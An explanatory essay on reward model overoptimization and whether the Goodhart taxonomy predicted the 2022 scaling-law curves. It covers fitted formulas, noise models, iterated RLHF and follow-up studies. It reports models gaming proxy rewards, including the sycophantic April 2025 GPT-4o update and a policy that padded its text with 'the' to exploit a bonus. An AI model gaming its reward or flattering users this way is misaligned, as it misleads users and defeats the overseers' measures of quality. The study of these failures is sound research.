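# Whether the Goodhart taxonomy made quantitative predictions about reward overoptimization

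## Goodhart's law, its four categories and reward overoptimization

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they start using it as a target. It comes from monetary economics but applies wherever somebody optimizes a number that stands in for something harder to measure, as AI developers do whenever they train a language model against an automatic score. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, divided the failures the law describes into four kinds. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how a language model's true quality rises and then falls as the automatic score it is trained against increases, and discussed their results in Garrabrant's terms.

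In that episode, the experimenters may have used the categories to decide what to look for and to form some idea of what they would find. Or they may have had their curves first and applied the categories to them afterward.

### The law and its four categories

The British economist Charles Goodhart stated his law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. In the early 1970s, central banks had begun using the money supply to guide policy. Each bank chose the monetary aggregate (one of several definitions of how much money is in circulation) that had shown the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other disturbances could explain some of this, but the breakdown looked worst for the aggregates that the banks had targeted. Goodhart therefore said that any observed statistical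 regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned repost of a first-person account of the episode, describes the line as a humorous throwaway based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the shorter, popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It drops Goodhart's "tend to". Neither version specifies how fast the measure gets worse or at what point it starts to.

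The proxy, U, is the measure that somebody optimizes, and the true goal, V, is what they want. The error, X, is the difference between the two, so U = V + X. Garrabrant proposed that U and V diverge through at least four mechanisms, and MIRI's 2018 announcement, *New paper*, illustrates each with an example from basketball.

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest category. Selecting for a high proxy value also selects for a high error. For example, height helps in basketball, but the best player of the time was only 6'3", and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably play worse.

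Extremal Goodhart occurs when the proxy takes values so unusual that its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. For example, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk.

In causal Goodhart, somebody raises the proxy by a route that does not affect the goal. A person who wants to be taller notices that height goes with skill at basketball, and starts to practice. (Height is the goal in this example and skill the proxy, the reverse of the other three.)

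Adversarial Goodhart occurs when a second party with different aims learns what the proxy is and games it. For example, when height is the proxy, aspiring professionals might lie about how tall they are.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, added subtypes and simple equations. They divided extremal Goodhart into cases where the optimizer had learned too crude a model of the relationship and cases where the relationship itself changes past some boundary. They also clarified what each category requires. Regressional and extremal effects can arise merely from selecting among the states a system already has, while causal effects require an intervention in the system and adversarial effects require another agent. Manheim and Garrabrant cautioned that the forms often occur together, and they hoped the scheme would be "useful to explain many situations of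 interest". Explaining failures is a more modest aim than predicting them, though their wording does not rule out prediction.

### Reward models and how developers optimize them

The proxy in the 2022 experiments is the score of a reward model. Developers who want a language model to give helpful answers have the difficulty that it takes a careful human reader to judge helpfulness, and careful readers are slow and expensive. So the developers collect comparisons: a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. They then train a second model to predict the picks. The standard recipe, as the RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, derives from the Bradley–Terry model of preference. The reward model gives every answer a single number, r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is then

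P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a two-point lead means A wins about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Gao and colleagues set it at the language model's average score before any optimization.

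A trained reward model can score any number of answers with little compute, and developers have two main ways to push the score up. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n answers from the language model, score them all and keep the highest-scoring one, without changing the model. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm repeatedly has the model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In both cases, "policy" means the way of producing answers, so best-of-64 is a different policy from a single draw.

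Researchers usually measure the amount of optimization by KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the starting one. Each answer has a probability under both policies, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old, taken over the answers that the new policy produces. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and zero nats means that the policy has not changed.

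OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law*, an explanatory post from 2022, includes a case that makes the scale easier to picture. Suppose the new policy draws only from some subset of answers, keeping their relative frequencies, and the old policy produced an answer in that subset with probability p. The divergence is then −log p. A policy confined in this way to answers that used to turn up one time in a thousand sits about 6.9 nats from where it started. Best-of-n is roughly a matter of taking the top 1/n of answers, so one would guess a divergence of log n, and the exact figure is a little lower:

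KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The divergence is 0.6 nats for best-of-4, 3.2 for best-of-64 and about 10 for best-of-60,000. It grows only with the logarithm of n, so each additional nat requires nearly three times as many samples. Developers who want to optimize harder therefore turn to reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues plot their results against the square root of the divergence, d, because KL behaves like a squared distance. They also warn against using this scale to compare methods, since reinforcement learning moves a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n does for a similar gain in reward.

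### What overoptimization looks like

As optimization increases, the proxy score and the true score both rise at first. The proxy score keeps rising, since the procedure is designed to raise it, while the true score rises more slowly, levels off and then falls. Overoptimization is the stretch beyond the true score's peak. In the settings that OpenAI had studied by the time of its post, such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats of optimization before the true score began to drop.

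Drawing the second line requires some access to the true goal, and collecting enough human judgments is too expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. In experiments of this kind, V is the gold model's score. The design does not test whether the gold model itself matches what people want.

Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on training language models from human feedback, distinguishes overoptimization from the similar problem of overfitting. An overfitted model scores well on its training examples but badly on new ones, measured by the same metric. An overoptimized model improves on the proxy even for new prompts, but the proxy is a flawed measure of the intended goal. Gao and colleagues instead count overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a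 finite set of samples.

Lambert also describes a commercial case, OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained the update partly on a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reinforcement learning optimized that signal until it overpowered the primary rewards, and the updated model validated nearly anything, including one user's feeling of being both a god and a prophet. Offline benchmarks looked good, and users in comparison tests preferred the new version. Expert testers reported that it felt off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. It withdrew the update three days after release.

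### Prediction, accommodation and three grades of prediction

Choosing between the two readings of the 2022 work requires a distinction from the philosophy of science. A theory predicts a result if nobody built the theory to fit it, and accommodates the result if somebody did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) includes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher that shows why the distinction might matter. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and adds that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another person writes down all hundred results beforehand, also ending in heads, and is right about the first 99. Both now have the same theory and the same evidence for it, yet most people would trust the second person far more about the hundredth toss, because that person apparently has a method of predicting tosses, while the first only had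 to remember them.

John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that a hypothesis proposed in advance usually has some independent ground, and that this ground lends the extra weight. Accommodation, which means fitting a hypothesis to data already known, can also be sound. In Colin Howson's example, somebody draws many tickets from an urn with replacement, notes what fraction are black, and infers that the urn holds about that fraction. The data support this hypothesis very well even though it was derived from them, because the model of the drawing was secure to begin with. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the difference between prediction and accommodation to overfitting. A hypothesis with enough adjustable parts will fit the accidents of the data as well as the pattern, and one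 cannot tell from a fit to old results which it has fitted.

*An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (Dellsén, 2025) points out that early writers distinguished prediction from accommodation by time, so a prediction had to come before the evidence. Later writers have asked whether the theorist used the evidence in building the theory. Astronomers knew about the oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein, but on the usual account he did not use it to construct general relativity, so it can still count as a prediction. Garrabrant cannot have built the four Goodhart categories in 2017 to fit curves from 2022, so in that narrow sense the taxonomy itself is not accommodation. It remains open whether anyone drew a consequence from the categories that the curves might have contradicted. Karl Popper objected that adherents of Freudian psychoanalysis and Marx's theory of history could explain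 any conceivable outcome. Because the four Goodhart mechanisms often occur together, the taxonomy is open to the same objection unless its users state beforehand which mechanism will dominate and what it will look like in the data.

Predictions also differ in how easily they can be proved wrong. The psychologist Paul Meehl contrasted theories in physics, which typically predict a value, with theories in psychology, which typically predict only the sign of a difference, such as one group scoring higher than another. Meehl (1967) argued that more precise measurement makes tests harder for theories in physics to pass but easier for theories in psychology. Almost any two groups differ slightly, a precise enough study will detect the difference, and a guess at its sign is right about half the time.

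It helps to sort predictions about curves into three grades. The lowest is direction, meaning whether things will get better or worse. The next is shape, which may be monotonic (always rising or always falling), single-peaked or abrupt. The highest is a number, such as a slope, a threshold or a turning point.

In a school that pays its teachers according to exam scores, those scores are the proxy and the pupils' understanding is the true goal. An outside examiner measures understanding by interviewing some pupils. The amount of optimization is the weekly hours of drill on past papers. A parent who says that too much drill will harm understanding is predicting a direction. A second parent predicts a shape by saying that understanding will rise over the first few hours of drill, reach one peak and then decline. This rules out both a steady but slowing rise and a sudden collapse at some level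 of drill. A third parent says that the peak will come at six hours a week.

The first parent is hard to prove wrong because they never said how much drill is too much. Interviews at four or five levels of drill could prove the second wrong. The third is wrong if the peak is at three hours, and had to decide how to measure both drill and understanding before making the claim.

A correct quantitative prediction does not always support a theory. Suppose the head teacher plots understanding at one, two, three and four hours of drill, fits a smooth curve, extends it and correctly predicts a peak at six hours. This is the strongest kind of prediction, but it came from extending the curve, which required no opinion about why drill stops helping. Calling the downward bend "extremal Goodhart" would not have changed the predicted peak.

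## The 2022 scaling-law experiment: whether the curves or the categories came first

Gao and colleagues made the same kind of prediction as the head teacher, by extending a fitted curve to much stronger optimization. Their paper describes the order of the work in enough detail to show that the curves came before the categories.

### The design of the experiment

Gao and colleagues used models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. In most runs, the policy had 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and had already learned from human demonstrations to follow instructions. The gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. To make 100,000 synthetic comparisons, they had the policy write pairs of answers, scored both with the gold model, and always marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They set aside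 a tenth of the comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They also trained two smaller proxies but excluded them because both did hardly better than chance and did not fit the trend.

They then optimized the policy against each proxy, separately using best-of-n sampling and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They recorded the proxy score, the gold score and the KL divergence from the starting policy throughout. They scaled the gold scores to a variance of one, so a gold score of 0.5 is half a standard deviation above the starting point. In further runs, they varied the number of comparisons and tried a 6-billion-parameter policy.

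### The two formulas and their peaks

Let R be the optimized policy's average true score, with d again the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues found that the curves followed

R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning

R = d(α − β log d).

The researchers fitted the coefficients α and β, both positive, to the data, and their values differ across proxies and between the two methods. Roughly, α determines the early rise and β the later fall.

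The best-of-n formula multiplies out to αd − βd². Its slope, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/2β, where the score peaks at α²/4β. A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs. The score returns to its starting level at d = α/β, twice the distance of the peak. The reinforcement learning formula has the slope α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. The peak is therefore at d = exp(α/β − 1), and its height is β times that distance. The score returns to its starting level at e (about 2.7) times the distance of the peak.

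With invented coefficients of α = 0.6 and β = 0.15, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, with a true score of 0.6. Reaching that peak takes about 147 samples per prompt. The true score returns to zero at 16 nats, which would require about 24 million samples per prompt. For reinforcement learning, invented coefficients of α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 give a peak at d = exp(1.5), about 4.5, or 20 nats, with a true score of 0.90. The score returns to zero at about 148 nats.

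Small errors in the coefficients matter much more for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n. If β is 10% lower, the best-of-n peak moves from 4 nats to 4.9, but the reinforcement learning peak moves from 20 nats to 35. Predicting when to stop training therefore requires a precise value for the ratio of α to β. Predicting the shape of the curve doesn't, because both formulas have exactly one peak whenever the coefficients are positive. Anyone who adopts either formula has already predicted a rise followed by a fall.

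### How the authors arrived at the formulas

Gao and colleagues write that they chose the formulas "through experimentation" with all the curves in the paper. An appendix lists the alternatives they tried for reinforcement learning. They would have preferred a formula with a finite slope at the start, which theirs lacks. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) made the slope finite but extrapolated much worse. A power of d also made it finite but added a third adjustable coefficient, and the best fits had such small exponents that the curve was close to the logarithmic one. All of these reasons concern curve fitting rather than why a proxy fails.

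They settled on the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats). They then ran a new experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the true scores followed the extended curve. They call this a "true advance prediction", and the description is accurate. In the invented example, the true score falls only from a peak of 0.60 to 0.57 at n = 1,000, and the formula puts it at 0.40 at n = 60,000. A curve that levelled off after 6 nats would have fitted the early data about as well but missed the later fall.

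The corresponding check for reinforcement learning was weaker. The researchers fitted the coefficients to the early part of each run and compared the result with the later part, but they had already seen the whole curves when they chose the formula, and they chose it partly because it extrapolated well.

The prediction for 60,000 samples needed a formula with two coefficients and a set of scores up to 1,000 samples, but no view about noise, unusual answers, causes or adversaries. The authors may well have had the taxonomy in mind while they worked, but they name none of its four categories before their discussion section. One hypothesis they do report is that two reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and training data. They found weak evidence for it. They also thought that a larger policy might overoptimize sooner,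 but both policy sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In their introduction, they hoped that measurements like theirs would help others develop models of Goodhart's law later.

### Matching the coefficients to the categories

In the discussion section, Gao and colleagues use Manheim and Garrabrant's version of the taxonomy to interpret their two coefficients, starting with regressional Goodhart. If the error X is independent of V and both are normally distributed, the expected true score rises in fixed proportion to the proxy score, however hard one selects. Such an error can slow the rise but cannot cause a fall. The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, and the linear part of the true score grows as αd. They therefore interpret the difference between the two slopes as the amount of regressional Goodhart. On this interpretation, a larger α means less regressional Goodhart,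 other things being equal.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall, and so most of β, to extremal Goodhart. As the policy moves away from its starting point, it writes answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are a poorer guide to the true goal. The paper found that β was smaller for larger reward models and interprets this as a sign that they are more robust. It gives causal and adversarial effects no coefficients of their own.

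Inferring a further cause from normal noise is valid, and here a category does exclude an outcome. But the 2022 paper acknowledges that the noise might not be normal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) simulates that possibility. It draws the true score V and the error X independently, adds them to get U, and keeps the sample with the highest U out of as many as 65,536. When the error was normal, V kept rising with the number of samples. Whether V eventually fell back depended on how heavy the error's tail was, meaning how often the error took extreme values. The simulation has no training distribution for the samples to leave, so a falling true score is not enough to identify an out-of-distribution failure.

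Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) provide better evidence for the extremal reading in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They treat overoptimization as a consequence of distribution shift, the growing difference between the answers the policy writes and those the reward model was trained on. To correct for this, they retrain the reward model during the run on the original comparisons, giving more weight to those whose answers the current policy would be likely to write. This requires no new labels, and it led to better final policies in both summarization and chatbot tasks. If the shift had been harmless, the reweighting should not have helped. They did not fit the 2022 formulas, however, so their results don't show how much of β the shift accounts for.

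The measurement of the regressional part is also weak because it requires a slope for the proxy score. Gao and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that they could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, and that a straight line in d did not fit the best-of-n data well. The definition of regressional Goodhart also gives no reason to expect that α would change smoothly with reward model size in best-of-n, while a single value would serve for all sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters in reinforcement learning.

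In the reinforcement learning formula, log d is negative when d is below 1, so the β term adds to the true score, which an extremal failure would hardly do. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" says that the formula probably does not hold near the origin, but the division between the two terms is arbitrary further out as well, because it depends on the unit of measurement. Measuring KL divergence in bits instead of nats multiplies every d by about 1.2, and the same curve then has a new α that contains a portion of the old β. With the coefficients 0.5 and 0.2, the ratio of α to β goes from 2.5 to about 2.7 though the reward model and the policy are unchanged, so the ratio is a doubtful measure of a mechanism. In the best-of-n formula, a change of unit rescales both coefficients without mixing them.

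Gao announced the paper on a forum under the username leogao and described the matches between coefficients and categories as "initial correspondences". One commenter objected that the interpretation did not make sense, because there was no reason for Goodhart effects to separate so neatly. The commenter promised to think of an example but did not give one in that exchange. leogao replied that at least part of the regressional case does separate cleanly, where the proxy is the true score plus noise of the kind the paper's proof assumes, but agreed that the rest was "a bit blurry". This is a large concession, because the part that separates cleanly cannot produce the downturn that makes the curves interesting.

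### The forecast for repeated rounds of training

The paper does contain one forecast in which the categories appear. Developers often train a reward model, optimize the policy for a while, collect new comparisons on the new policy's answers, and train the reward model again. This is iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback, or iterated RLHF. Gao and colleagues asked what their formula implies if a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds with a fresh reward model in each. They assumed that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. Each round then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k of them come to

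R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Using k equal rounds instead of one over the same total distance d raises the true score by βd log k. With the invented coefficients 0.5 and 0.2 and a total distance of 4.5, one round gives a true score of 0.90, two give 1.52, three give 1.88 and four give 2.14, so each additional round adds less. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" expects the formula to fail for very short rounds, so this calculation does not hold for arbitrarily large k.

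In the taxonomy's terms, the forecast is that iteration reduces extremal Goodhart but not regressional Goodhart, which is how leogao summarized it. But iteration leaves the α term unchanged only because that term is proportional to distance, so k pieces of length d/k add up to the same αd, whatever α stands for. The forecast about mechanisms therefore depends on whether each term of the formula is matched to the right mechanism. It is also open to doubt because a reward model retrained on more comparisons should become less noisy, which should shrink the regressional effect too.

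Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) come closest to a test in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 410 million, and proxies of 70 million and 160 million, and repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds. The gap between proxy and true score narrowed from round to round, and the true score attainable at a given KL divergence rose. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

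This agrees with the forecast in direction. Diminishing gains also loosely fit a logarithm, although a logarithm never levels off. However, Wolf and colleagues did not fit α or β or compare their gains with log k, and their most successful method breaks both of the forecast's assumptions. It pooled the comparisons from all rounds, so the reward model had more data each time and its coefficients would not necessarily stay constant. It also restarted the policy from the original checkpoint in every round, so the distances did not accumulate across rounds.

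When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, which is closer to what the formula describes, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average true score did not get above zero in the third and fourth. This does not refute the forecast either, because each round lasted a fixed 6,000 steps, whereas the forecast assumes that a fixed total distance is split into ever shorter rounds. Shorter rounds might have ended before the policy overoptimized. Wolf and colleagues do show that iteration can help, and that the results depend heavily on where each round starts.

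Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, give a reason to doubt that the coefficients stay constant. In their analysis, a policy that exploits a reward model's blind spots also generates the data for the next reward model, and retraining on those data can reinforce the errors. They found this especially likely in small networks when the reward model had too little capacity to represent the true goal. β could then grow from one round to the next, and iteration would help by less than βd log k or even do harm. None of these studies measured the α part separately across rounds, so the claim that iteration does not affect regressional Goodhart remains untested.

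### What later work kept and what it changed

The rise and fall of the true score has held up well with other models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced it with open models for both best-of-n and PPO, and found, as in 2022, that the amount of training data affected it. They did not refit the formulas. They could run best-of-n with at most 12,500 samples, or 8.4 nats, and had difficulty seeing any decline in that range until they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons. The random mislabelling brought out the downturn, which the 2022 paper attributes mostly to extremal Goodhart, even though random errors seem closer to regressional Goodhart. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) also reports a true score that rises and then falls under PPO, with a third family of models.

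In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) applied the formula to algorithms that train the language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. The best known of these is direct preference optimization (DPO). They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize online posts, using three such algorithms and seven strengths of the constraint that keeps a model near its starting point. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset, instead of using a gold score. These win rates again rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the algorithms. Many runs with a loose constraint performed best after a quarter of the training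 data.

The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But Rafailov and colleagues report that a quadratic in d, essentially the formula Gao and colleagues had used only for best-of-n, did about as well. So the general shape carried over, but the data were not enough to choose between the two formulas. The result also weakens the link between coefficients and mechanisms. These algorithms do not query a separate reward model, and Rafailov and colleagues caution that the causes of the decline may differ from those in ordinary RLHF. If different causes can produce curves of the same form, the cause cannot be identified from the form alone.

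leogao suspected that there were reasons behind the formulas, and theorists have since supplied some of them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) keeps the pattern of a rise in proportion to d followed by a decline. It derives the rise from a model in which an optimizer picks among normally distributed rewards, and it adds a law for the amount of comparison data. The derivation uses information theory and does not use the four categories.

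The true score does not always rise to a single peak and then fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out conditions under which the average true score under best-of-n has a single turning point. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarizes that analysis as showing that the true score may also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall first and then rise. The simplest case of a harmless error is a proxy that equals the true score plus a constant. It gives every answer the wrong score but ranks them all correctly, so no amount of selection can lower the true score.

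*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) goes further and calculates roughly where the turn comes, for problems whose answers are either correct or incorrect. Suppose that the proxy scores of correct answers are normally distributed with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and those of incorrect answers with mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, best-of-n helps at first. With enough samples, though, the highest-scoring incorrect answer overtakes the highest-scoring correct one, at about

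n = exp((μ₁ − μ₂)² / 2(σ₂ − σ₁)²).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, the turning point comes at about 260 samples. When the distributions are close to normal, a researcher could estimate the two means and two standard deviations from a modest set of scored answers and compute the turning point without seeing the true score fall.

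## Regressional Goodhart: noise in the proxy

Regressional Goodhart is the only category that Gao and colleagues turned into an equation. Nearly five years before their data, Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy* advised anyone who faces only this effect to keep choosing the option with the largest proxy value. The proxy will overstate how good that option is, but the option will "still be better in expectation than options with a smaller proxy value." Garrabrant therefore called the effect by far the most benign of the four. He also called it the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever the proxy and the goal are not exactly the same.

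This predicts the shape of the curve. If noise is the proxy's only flaw, the expected true value should rise with the proxy value and never turn down, so a single-peaked curve would prove the prediction wrong. Whether the prediction holds depends on the kind of noise, but the post refers only to "some noise". In 2018, Manheim and Garrabrant specified normally distributed noise added to the goal, and again concluded that options above a high proxy threshold should be better than average.

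### The normal case as a null hypothesis

Suppose that V and X are independent and that both follow normal distributions. Independence makes the covariance of V and U equal to Var(V), the variance of the true goal. It also makes the variance of U equal to Var(V) + Var(X). When two variables are jointly normal, the expected value of one given the other lies on a straight line, whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the known variable. Writing E[V | U = u] for the average true value of options with proxy score u, this gives

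E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[U]) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

If V has a standard deviation of 2 and X a standard deviation of 1, the variances are 4 and 1 and the slope is 0.8. An option that scores 10 points above average then has an expected true value 8 points above average, and the other 2 points are error. Best-of-100 reaches a proxy score about 5.6 points above average, of which 4.5 are true value and 1.1 are error. Best-of-1,000 reaches about 7.2, of which 5.8 are true value. The error grows, but the true value grows four times as fast. Swapping the two standard deviations lowers the slope to 0.2, so selection still increases true value, but by much less.

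Gao and colleagues prove this equation in an appendix for a normally distributed true score. It is exact if the error is also normal, and approximate if the error stays within a very narrow range. They used it as a null hypothesis. Noise of this kind could not have caused the fall in the true score, so they concluded that either the noise violated their assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect was present. They made this argument after seeing the curves, but the commitment had been in print since 2017, before the curves existed, so this was a real test of the claim that noise alone was responsible.

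Gao and colleagues could also have used the equation to predict true scores in advance, but their paper reports no such prediction. They could compute both scores for any answer, so they could have fitted a straight line to the true scores of unoptimized answers against their proxy scores, then extended it to predict true scores at higher proxy scores. The gap between the line and the measured curve would have shown how much of the shortfall was not ordinary noise.

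### Why the kind of noise matters

The steady rise occurs whenever the error is independent of V and has a log-concave density, even if V is not normal. Log-concave means that a graph of the density's logarithm never bends upward. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify.

The same proxy score could come from a good answer with a small error or a mediocre answer with a large one. If the score is one point higher, both explanations require one more point of error. With a log-concave density, that extra point reduces the probability by at least as large a proportion when the error is already large. The mediocre answer therefore becomes no more likely relative to the good one, and usually less likely. The same holds for any such pair, so the expected true value cannot fall as the proxy score rises. It can level off with exponential error, because each additional point reduces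 the probability by the same proportion.

The 2017 advice also covers other kinds of noise, and for some of them it is wrong. Suppose that V has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that a careless judge adds or subtracts 3 points at random. An answer that scores 0.5 is either a bad answer (−2.5) that gained 3 points or an outstanding one (3.5) that lost 3. The bad answer is about twenty times as likely, so the expected true value is about −2.2. By symmetry, an answer that scores −0.5 has an expected true value of about 2.2. The answer with the higher score therefore has a much lower expected true value, even though the noise is independent, bounded and zero on average. At higher scores, the expected true value rises again.

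Heavy-tailed error does more lasting damage. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 triggers a glitch in the reward model that adds a huge bonus to its score, and that the bonus varies widely in size and is unrelated to quality. The proxy is otherwise perfect, and V is again standard normal. Best-of-100 rarely includes a glitch and has an expected true value of about 2.5. Best-of-30,000 includes at least one about 95% of the time, and the answer with the largest bonus then gets the top score. The expected true value falls to about 0.2, close to that of a random answer.

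In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove general results of this kind for independent errors. If the error's tail shrinks faster than exponentially and V has no upper limit, the expected true value above a proxy threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed, in a slightly stronger sense than the usual one, and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value returns to the average for unselected options. They call this outcome catastrophic, although it leaves the optimizer no worse off than before.

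They also prove that a limit on KL divergence does not solve the problem. If the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, a policy could give answers with errors above 1,000 a total probability of 1%, instead of one in a billion. This raises the average proxy score by at least about 10 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats. Giving errors above a million a probability of one in 100,000 also raises the average by at least about 10 points, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. The average true value barely changes in either case. The theorem establishes only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely let both the proxy score and the divergence grow.

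Their best-of-n simulations used the standard deviations from the example above (2 for V and 1 for X) for all but one error distribution. They drew V from a normal distribution or a moderately heavy-tailed one, and ran 100 trials at each sample size. With log-normal or Student-t error, both heavy-tailed, the true value peaked at roughly 100 to 1,000 samples in five of six combinations and then declined. In the sixth, it peaked near the top of the range. With error from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, selection never clearly improved the true value.

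Most of these peaks lie well within the range Gao and colleagues covered, so the first of their two explanations, that the noise violated their assumptions, was a serious possibility.

### Whether reward models have heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model, which are more like the answers a policy would produce. The smaller model's scores on random sequences and Starling's scores on the chat model's texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random sequences were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail.

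Random sampling is a poor way to find very rare high scores, so they also searched for them directly, with a method developed for attacking language models. The best sequence they found scored only about 2 points above the chat model's average and was astronomically improbable. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model and gain about 0.02 points. The search found nothing like the enormous scores at little divergence that the theorem about KL divergence describes.

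This evidence is about the tail of the proxy score U, but the theorems are about the error X. A light-tailed U suggests a light-tailed X but doesn't guarantee it, because heavy tails in V and X could in principle cancel. The search also covered only a tiny part of the space of possible texts.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, the theorems rule out overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because error and true value are not independent. The features that earn an answer an undeserved score may also make it worse. They also mention the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones do not. Measurements of the error tails in the 2022 models could have distinguished between these explanations, but Gao and colleagues did not report any.

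When Kwa and colleagues deliberately added a heavy-tailed error, training did exploit it. They treated a reward model's score as the true value and added a bonus that depended on how often a text contained the word "the". Under PPO, a 1-billion-parameter model wrote fairly normal text at first, but later filled its answers with "the" as the proxy score passed one billion. They note that clipping the rewards, a common precaution, would have prevented this.

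### A test that requires only independence

One prediction holds for any distribution of the error, provided that the error is independent of V and V has a finite average. Selecting for a high proxy score may not raise the average of V, but it cannot lower it. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical appendix to a series of forum posts, includes a short proof. If the error is fixed at some value x, the options with a proxy score of at least t are those with V of at least t − x, and the average of V above any cut-off is at least the average of V overall. This is true for every x, so it is also true when the error varies.

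The argument extends to any procedure that favors an option more the higher its proxy score, including best-of-n. It does not extend to picking options with one exact score, as the careless judge example shows. Pure noise can make the true score fall from its peak if the noise is heavy-tailed, but it cannot make the true score fall below its starting level, except by sampling accident.

Gao and colleagues' graphs set the starting level at zero. Both of their formulas eventually fall below zero, and they describe the β term as implying an unbounded loss in the limit. No independent error could cause such a loss under best-of-n. But the limit lies far beyond the data, and in describing their results, they do not mention any run in which the true score ended below zero.

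Under the best-of-n formula, the score returns to zero at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks. The largest experiment by Gao and colleagues reached 10 nats, so a run would have crossed zero only if its score peaked by about 2.5 nats, or 32 samples. A proxy that keeps improving the score beyond that point cannot fail the test within the range they measured.

The shape of the curve's decline is weaker evidence, though it counts somewhat against a purely regressional account. Under pure noise, the true score cannot fall below its starting level, so its decline must eventually flatten. In the best-of-n formula, the decline keeps getting steeper, and the measured scores followed that formula up to 60,000 samples, though they might have flattened with more.

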